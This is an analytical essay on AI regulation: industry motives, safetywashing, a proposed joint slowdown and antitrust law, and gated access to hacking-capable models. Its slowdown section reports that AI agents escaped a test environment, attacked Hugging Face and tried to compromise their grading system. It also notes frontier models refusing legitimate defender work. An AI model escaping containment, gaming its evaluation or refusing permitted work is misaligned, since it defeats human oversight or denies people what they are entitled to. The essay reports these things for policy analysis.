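*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written comments to government agencies in 40 American proceedings about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. This gives little support to the idea that companies influence rules by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in written comments.

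### Safety from China

Appeals to the national interest are often safety arguments too. People who make them warn that a hostile country will build more powerful AI first, and propose removing rules that slow down domestic companies. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing the race to China, but Congress did not enact it.

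Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but argues that deregulation would solve them only if three assumptions hold: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that safety rules slow companies down substantially, and that the country ends up safer overall despite the risks of weaker oversight.

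Abiri rejects all three. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards might soon disappear while the added danger remained. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment, because companies dislike uncertainty about what the law will require. He points out that dangerous capabilities spread along with useful ones, so a model that helps people make biological weapons would threaten the United States even if an American company had built it.

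Supporters of deregulation can also cite the shrinking gap. If American developers are seven months ahead, a safety rule that delays them by three months still leaves them four months ahead. If they are only two months ahead, the same rule puts them a month behind. The dispute therefore depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. It matters little if the other side will soon have the same capability anyway, but it could matter a great deal if the first country to reach some capability can use it to stop others from catching up.

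The China argument is much stronger against limits on training than against tests before release. A rule that delays a model's sale to the public need not delay its development, so the government could still use the model for defence in the meantime. A company that uses the argument against both kinds of rule overstates it.

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests. It clearly serves them, but OpenAI's change of emphasis may be a better clue to motive. In 2023, when senators were worried about AI's dangers, Altman told them the government should license it. In 2025, when the administration treated safety rules as a threat to American leadership, his company told it that China was catching up. Both statements may have been sincere, but each also suited its audience.

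### Safety work in place of rules

A company can also influence regulation through its technical work. In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu described how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software that made copyright law harder to enforce. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies his idea to techniques that AI companies present as protective. Some help a company avoid an existing law by placing its activities outside the law's definitions, and others help it shape future laws.

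Federated learning is an example of avoiding regulation. Normally a company collects people's data on its own servers and trains a model there. In federated learning, the company sends the model to people's phones, each phone trains it on the data it holds, and only the resulting changes go back to the company, which combines them. Because the company never holds the data, this protects privacy but also makes inspection difficult. In a 2021 submission on the draft AI Act, Google argued that such techniques would make it hard to show that its training data met the law's standards, or to give regulators direct access to it.

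Encryption can similarly protect personal data while helping a company learn more. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match encrypted records and find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Neither company had to show the other its raw data, and Google could argue that it never saw anyone's identifiable purchases, but it still learned more about whether its advertisements worked.

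Synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real data, may weaken people's claims over their work. A developer can train one model on real photographs and a second on pictures the first generates, then argue that the second didn't use anyone's work or require consent. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as safe from copyright claims, though up to 14% of its training images may have come from another company's AI model trained on real pictures.

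These cases concern privacy, bias and copyright more than the catastrophic risks behind licensing proposals. The closer parallel is with evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Yew and Judge observe that companies' voluntary policies treat these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but that the same companies call the science young when legislators propose binding rules. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent", and in 2024 Amodei gave the same reason for not legislating on it "too prescriptively, too early". The proposed remedy is then more research, which companies help fund and which makes their voluntary policies look more scientific.

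The two descriptions can both be true. A test that is wrong a quarter of the time may be good enough to make a cautious company add a safeguard, yet too unreliable for a court that could fine the company millions. Amodei was also writing about a bill that he ended up mildly favouring. But if the tests are too unreliable for a law, the public shouldn't put much trust in a promise that depends on them either. A law also doesn't have to specify the tests. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods, but requires it to publish its framework and follow it.

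Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in two other areas. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its value to innovation, and the final law has an exemption. Since people disagree about what counts as open source, a company may gain from the exemption by using the label loosely. Techniques that have one AI system correct another can also make human oversight seem unnecessary. For example, documents from the European Parliament's archive service state that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, "ensures" that the model follows them, though no training method can guarantee this.

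Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect people, or that companies always adopt them in bad faith. Encryption can hide messages from both thieves and regulators. Showing that a technique stood in for regulation requires evidence that a stronger rule was likely without it. This is difficult to show even for SB 1047, because the bill faced many objections besides the objection that testing was immature.

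Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, thinks the problem begins with what people mean by safety. He argues that people commonly call a system safe if it does nothing visibly unexpected or undesirable. In his example, an AI system rejects a woman's job application for reasons related to her sex. The software hasn't crashed or been hacked. If it gives no reasons, she may never find out what happened, and the company can continue to call it safe.

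He had in mind President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government but didn't make them publish the results. Deepak P. describes three other kinds of openness that the debate over AI safety had mostly ignored: access to a system's code and training data, a statement of the goals its makers gave it, and a reason for each decision it makes. The rejected applicant needs the reason for her rejection, which a confidential report on weapons tests doesn't give her.

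There is a good reason to keep some weapons tests confidential, as the licensing example showed, but no such reason applies to hiring. His argument is therefore strong against people who treat "safe" as a synonym for "good for society" and much weaker against confidential testing for weapons. He also says that talk of AI safety has already pulled the EU's AI Act away from protecting people. His main evidence is the wording of a 2023 press release, and the Act itself still includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights in its purpose. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, which ended even the duty to report to the government.

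A narrow idea of safety can also mislead when companies turn it into a score. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress in safety. The study combined each model's results on general ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including results on a popular test of whether models give truthful answers.

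Suppose a company trains a larger model that does better at mathematics, reading and coding. Its score on a truthfulness test also rises, from 60 to 75, simply because it stores more facts. The company can announce a 15-point gain in safety without having done any safety work. The larger model does give fewer false answers, but it may also store more information about making weapons, which the test doesn't measure. A law that accepted such scores as proof of safety would favour whichever company could afford the largest model.

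Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. A researcher can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, by reporting progress on a badly chosen test. Several members of Ren's team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. The team took that danger seriously and complained that poor tests draw effort away from addressing it.

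### Evidence that the concern is sincere

The simplest reply to the charge that safety is a pretext is that the people accused were worried about AI before they had anything to gain. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few days later, he called for governments to regulate it. He didn't yet have an AI company to protect, so it is hard to believe that he invented the danger for the Senate in 2023. His earlier warnings don't explain, however, why he preferred a licence to some other rule.

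Some interviewees in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also thought that parts of the industry were sincere. A policy analyst said that some companies could fully agree that public health and safety should come first. Another interviewee added that people with more selfish aims could take over a genuine position, by accident or on purpose, which would be another alliance of bootleggers and Baptists.

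Acts that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. Anthropic says it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic couldn't have known how much it was giving up, and its early model might have sold badly. Still, a company that cared only about market share would have had little reason to wait. In 2026, developers proposed slowing the whole industry down. Doing so would cost them more, but the proposals also raise concerns about collusion.

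Other commitments restrict companies less than they seem to. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change how they used Claude or interrupt its availability. A promise to act at some future level of capability has little effect until a model reaches that level. A reputation for safety can also attract customers, so even a burdensome safety measure may partly be an investment.

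Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its $20 million donation are ambiguous in the same way. The donation was a real expense whatever its motive, and the laws Anthropic supports bind it as well as its competitors. But SB 53 mostly requires things Anthropic was already doing, so complying takes less work for Anthropic than it would for a large developer that had never written a safety framework.

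## Is a joint slowdown by AI companies a safety measure or a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell or to keep its price up. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said the whole industry should slow down. They called this a safety measure and critics called it a cartel, but it could be both.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026. He argued for it because companies had begun to use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this would outrun their ability to understand and control their models.

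The other reason was an accident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them escaped the closed test environment. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

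His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access roughly equal to an employee's so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other developers.

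The agreement between developers raises the question of a cartel. Holland & Knight list several limits that Amodei suggested companies could adopt together, including limits on the computing power they use for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He thought regulation would work better because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. Since some of this could break antitrust law, which protects competition, he wanted the government either to mediate or to waive some restrictions. A mediator would notice if the talks moved from safety to prices, whereas with only a waiver, no official would be present.

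*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on November 30, relies more on legislation. It outlines a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block training as well as sales. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Companies would need no antitrust waiver under such a law, at least where the state set the limits itself, because they would be obeying the state rather than an agreement with each other.

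### "Go ahead"

Sam Altman agreed with the first essay and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it. But he thought research was unlikely to slow down and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. That would serve the public poorly, because customers would wait longer for products while recursive self-improvement continued as before inside the companies.

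Meta was more reserved. In a statement quoted in ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, did not endorse a joint limit. He said Meta was putting a growing share of its effort into alignment, which means making models reliably do what people intend, and that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling".

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei and Altman. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House therefore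 accepted a form of outside checks but not a slower pace. The administration also dismissed the idea of an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the cartel charge most fully in a post of September 13, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed no one's permission and should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He added that they had selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack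 could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models.

Sacks then proposed a test. If the companies slowed down by themselves, they would earn goodwill. If they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Neither outcome would be good evidence of the companies' motives. Sacks had already given a commercial explanation for slowing down by themselves, so a slowdown wouldn't prove good faith. And a company that sincerely feared its own models might still refuse if it expected a less careful competitor to overtake it.

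### Why support doesn't reveal a motive

Suppose only two firms can build frontier models. If both race, each earns 2. If both slow down, each earns 3, perhaps because they spend less on training. If only one races, it earns 4 by taking the other's customers, and the slow firm earns 1.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A races** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

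A and B each earn 1 more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing down together. An enforced agreement to slow down would let each earn 3. Two firms would sign it whether they were selfish or their managers seriously worried about a catastrophe.

These profits don't include the effect on the public, so the firms earn 3 each from a joint slowdown whether the public gains or loses. Suppose a year's slowdown delays $10 billion worth of benefits. If it also cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 5% to 2%, it avoids $30 billion in expected harm, and the public comes out $20 billion ahead. If it cuts the chance only from 0.5% to 0.2%, it avoids $3 billion, and the public loses $7 billion.

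Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth, because the firms that would profit from the agreement have the best evidence on the danger. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) complains that Amodei never explains how he got from the July accident to a captured internet within a year. Sacks admitted that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories.

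Critics have offered explanations for that profit that don't involve safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that AI companies lose money because of training costs, and that a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear of more aggressive competitors. This may well be true, but the companies would save the same money if the danger were real, so we can't conclude from the saving that they invented it.

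If Sacks is right about lawsuits, the numbers in the table are wrong. Suppose each firm that races also expects to lose 1.5 through damages and disappointed customers. Racing alone then earns 2.5, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Racing when the other firm races earns 0.5, less than the 1 from slowing down alone. Whatever the other firm does, each firm now does best by slowing down, so neither needs an agreement. The same is true for any expected loss above 1.

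This is plausible for an ordinary hacking incident, where a customer can identify the damage and sue, but much less so for the disasters Amodei describes, because no company could pay for them.

Support for the agreement does not reveal a company's motive. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds some evidence of sincerity in Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators, because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, whereas the later steps also bind its competitors. The newspaper's other article replies that even a burdensome promise becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everybody else. Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to match the promise. It is therefore better evidence of sincerity while it binds only Anthropic than it would be as part of a campaign for a law, though a sincere company would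 presumably want the law too.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. They treat price fixing, bid rigging and bare agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

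Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables would face much less legal risk than companies that promise each other to slow down. A federal statute on cooperative research offers joint projects only limited protection.

Competitors have cited safety to defend limits on competition before. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, so an engineer could not discuss fees until the client had chosen someone for the job. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, resulting in dangerous buildings.

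In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and an industry cannot argue that competition itself is bad for the public. The Court said such arguments belong before Congress, which can exempt an industry from the statute.

Amodei argues that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, much as the engineers argued about buildings. A judge could accept everything in his essay and still rule against a pacing agreement, so companies have a good reason to ask for a waiver. Honest competitors who feared a disaster would need one just as much as price-fixers would. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but the request alone doesn't prove that.

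The engineers' case also shows that governments can protect safety even when the defence fails. After the ruling, states could still license engineers and enforce building codes, which deal with dangerous designs directly and leave prices to the market. A law that set safety conditions for AI could do the same.

Antitrust experts mostly dislike the idea of an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was that the companies don't need one but that guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. One expert warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, and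 cited the engineers' case. Private plaintiffs could still sue despite a letter, so it might not be enough for companies that wanted to agree to limit training.

### Could anyone still catch up?

Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends heavily on what it limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index of capability, its closest competitor's scores 90 and a newcomer's scores 60, and each company could gain 20 points a year without a rule. If a rule limits each to 10 points a year, the scores after three years are 130, 120 and 90, and the gaps are unchanged. Suppose instead that no model may pass 110 until safety research has caught up. Gaining 20 points a year, the leader reaches 110 in six months, the competitor in a year and the newcomer in two and a half years. If the cap is still in place then, all three are level.

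Amodei's proposals could turn out to be either a safety measure or a cartel. Holland & Knight describe checkpoints, at which a model with some dangerous capability would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer could continue. These resemble the ceiling. Limits on the *rate* of progress resemble the first rule, unless they apply only to companies already at the frontier. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the two-firm problem if he means that no company should lose customers for being careful, but critics are right to worry if he means that today's leaders should keep their lead.

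However, the ceiling brings more companies to the same dangerous threshold, closely matched, and they may race as soon as the ceiling lifts. It is the better version for competition but could be worse for safety. Either version would also bring compliance costs, which burden small firms most.

Open-weight developers complicate the cartel theory. The American Conservative notes that Chinese models such as Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek threaten the business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and raises the possibility that they are the real target. But an agreement that bound only American companies would help the Chinese developers. They could catch up while the American companies waited, and customers who disliked American prices could switch to their cheaper models, so the agreement wouldn't work well as a cartel.

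A joint slowdown would work better if China slowed down too, or if export controls kept advanced chips from Chinese developers, and Amodei supports both. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in a passage Alberto quotes, accused him of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. But a sincere safety plan would also have to cover Chinese models, because a swarm that can seize the internet is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Critics and defenders would therefore both expect Amodei to support these measures, so his support is little evidence of his motive. The details of the rules would be better evidence. For example, a rule would be hard to defend as a safety measure if it restricted open-weight models that were much less dangerous than the closed models it allowed.

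### Who sets the pace, and who checks it?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) and would give that job to a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

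How a slowdown measures progress matters almost as much as who controls the pace. *AI #196*, by Zvi, reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A limit based on it would restrain a company that improves its models mainly by training them on more text, but it could miss a company that makes its gains later, by training models through trial and error on tasks. OpenAI may have proposed perplexity because it is easy to measure, but any company would prefer a measure that suits its own methods.

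Part 2 addresses some of this by giving the decision to the government. That makes a private cartel less likely, but it gives the state the same kind of power over companies that a licensing office would have. Amodei's outline includes a defined administrative process, which is some protection against abuse.

Checking compliance is difficult for a similar reason. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't punish it. The law outlined in Part 2 would fix this if Congress passed it. Sacks also disputes that METR, the research group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is independent of Anthropic.

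The American Conservative notes that railway cartels once lobbied for laws that made every company publish its rates, because secret discounts had let members undercut the agreed price. Embedded evaluators could likewise stop members of an AI cartel from cheating. In the two-firm example, a firm earns 4 instead of 3 by secretly racing while the other slows down, so a safety agreement needs an inspector for the same reason a cartel does.

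The information an evaluator shares can help distinguish a safety measure from a cartel. Telling a public agency whether a company's test environments are secure does little to help competitors keep prices high. It helps them much more if the evaluator tells each company how much computing power the others are using, although the companies might say they need that figure to trust one another.

### Slowing down alone

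The reply to Sacks is that a cautious firm falls behind and may not make the public any safer. In the two-firm example, a firm's earnings fall from 2 to 1 if it stops racing, and the other firm may still cause the disaster.

Part 2 adds that a leading company can push its competitors to adopt safer practices, because recruits and customers notice such practices, and that this works best when the company is ahead. If so, a company that falls behind loses some of its ability to make the field safer, as well as money. The argument is convenient for a leading company, since it lets the company count almost any commercial success as a contribution to safety. Amodei does admit that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

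Some AI companies slowed down on their own in 2026. After the July accident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) and work on its next Astra model, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI said the training pause was two weeks long. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment.

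These pauses cost money and delayed work, which counts in the companies' favour. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and a company that cared only about lawsuits would have stopped too. Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. Its delay is also hard for outsiders to judge, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule and how large a lead it had to spare. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf points out that Anthropic did not delay its share sale, which, according to Hot Air, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

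The pauses partly support Sacks, because they show that a company can slow down without an exemption. But they were short, and OpenAI's didn't keep it out of the market for long. By late November it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A leading company can probably survive being six weeks late, but a year's delay could push it off the frontier.

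A slower pace may not be the right remedy. Il Foglio questions the need for a global agreement to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment, and suggests certified containment, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases instead. This seems right for the July accident alone, but it doesn't address recursive self-improvement, where the worry is that models will change faster than anyone can study them. The case for a joint slowdown therefore depends mostly on that worry, and much less on the accident that drew attention to it.

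### Where the exemption and the bills stand

At the start of December 2026, companies that wanted to limit training together still had no antitrust exemption. Law360 reported that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, although Amodei's essay described a narrow waiver. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had yet to settle the bill's final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

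The most relevant safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. The original version uses the same computing threshold as California's law and would stop states from setting their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which is milder than the speed limit Amodei wants.

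Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Many of them want AI legislation, and some Republicans may join them. But Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

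## Who gains power when dangerous models are restricted?

A company can finish a dangerous model and limit who uses it instead of slowing down. It tests the model, decides that some capability, such as hacking, is too dangerous to sell to everyone, and chooses a group of users it trusts. Those users can repair their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model, and they may also work faster than their competitors. Everyone else has to take the company's word for the danger, because the best way to check it would be to test the model, and they don't have access to it.

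Restricting access leaves the developer in control of the model, but it creates market power only if access is very valuable to a business and its competitors can't find a substitute.

### Mythos and its first users

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners that would use it to secure their software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage.

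It makes sense to start with companies like these because a flaw in their software affects a huge number of people. People outside the companies benefit from the repairs too. For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw for every user. Anthropic would probably choose much the same partners whether it wanted to protect as many people as possible or to please its largest potential customers.

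Some of the partners sell security services. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. A small competitor without such a model would struggle to match that. But the claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Mythos, so a competitor without Mythos may have had a substitute.

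Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That month it also began selling a version called Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

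Splitting a model this way is a much lighter restriction than withholding it. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public version would serve many scientists almost as well. Security researchers lose more by using it, because its safeguards can block the work they need to do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

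In September, OpenAI similarly limited the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which the public can use with standard safeguards, to a small group that includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI also sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it decides which defenders to trust while courting them as customers.

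### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Its announcement described the kind of organisation it wanted but set no formal criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has listed detailed requirements for applicants since October 6. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it allows, for example | Who can apply |
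|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Analysing malicious software | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised attacks, building exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Attack tests on power grids and bank transfer systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malicious software | Individuals and organisations |
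| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks, building exploits | Organisations |

Anthropic's access requirements somewhat favour established firms. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. A talented new firm could fail to qualify, but a rule that admitted every new company would also admit those newly registered by criminals.

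OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor could justify accepting or refusing almost anyone, and it probably helps large companies. Only Daybreak Red loosens Astra's safeguards, and an organisation needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised model.

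Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI told applicants that its verification process did not support retries or appeals. It also admitted that it had removed some people's access because of a technical error, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. According to its current guidance, some applicants can now try again, but support staff can't override a final refusal or explain the checks behind it. The secrecy has a security purpose, since an attacker would learn from an explanation what to change next time, but an independent reviewer could still examine the decision in confidence.

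The limits on what approved users may sell could matter more for competition. Anthropic's own product Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. An outside firm that wants to build a security product on the same model needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. The restriction is reasonable because a careless reseller could give access to someone Anthropic had refused. But it also means a security firm may need a competitor's permission to launch a product.

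### Was the danger real?

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

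Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack.

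It is less clear that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just given its partners a great deal of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the project's existing tools.

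Anthropic also gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. Describing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so it published a cryptographic hash of the details instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. The hash doesn't show how serious a flaw was, but experts can judge that from the details.

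The danger was therefore real, even if it also served as a sales pitch. That supports restricting the model, but it doesn't settle who should have had access or for how long.

### The dispute over open weights

A developer could also publish the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could then test its claims and use the model without permission, including people in the regions where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak. But the developer couldn't take the weights back, and a skilled user could train the safeguards away. (Developers also use the word "open" loosely, for models whose training data they keep secret.)

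Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against restrictions in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He said licensing would leave large companies and governments with full access and everyone else with limited products. He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to threaten society, so is a small group that controls it. At the extreme, such a group might use its exclusive access to seize power.

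In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a policy of keeping AI in few hands makes society depend on a few companies and gets harder to enforce as models become cheaper to build. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by better defending the systems that attackers target.

The case for restriction is that defenders need more time than attackers. Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to write a fix and its customers need another 60 to install it, while an attacker with the same model needs two days to find the flaw and exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the customers are exposed for 88 days. If the maker gets it 90 days early, the customers aren't exposed at all. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), saying it wants to equip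 trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

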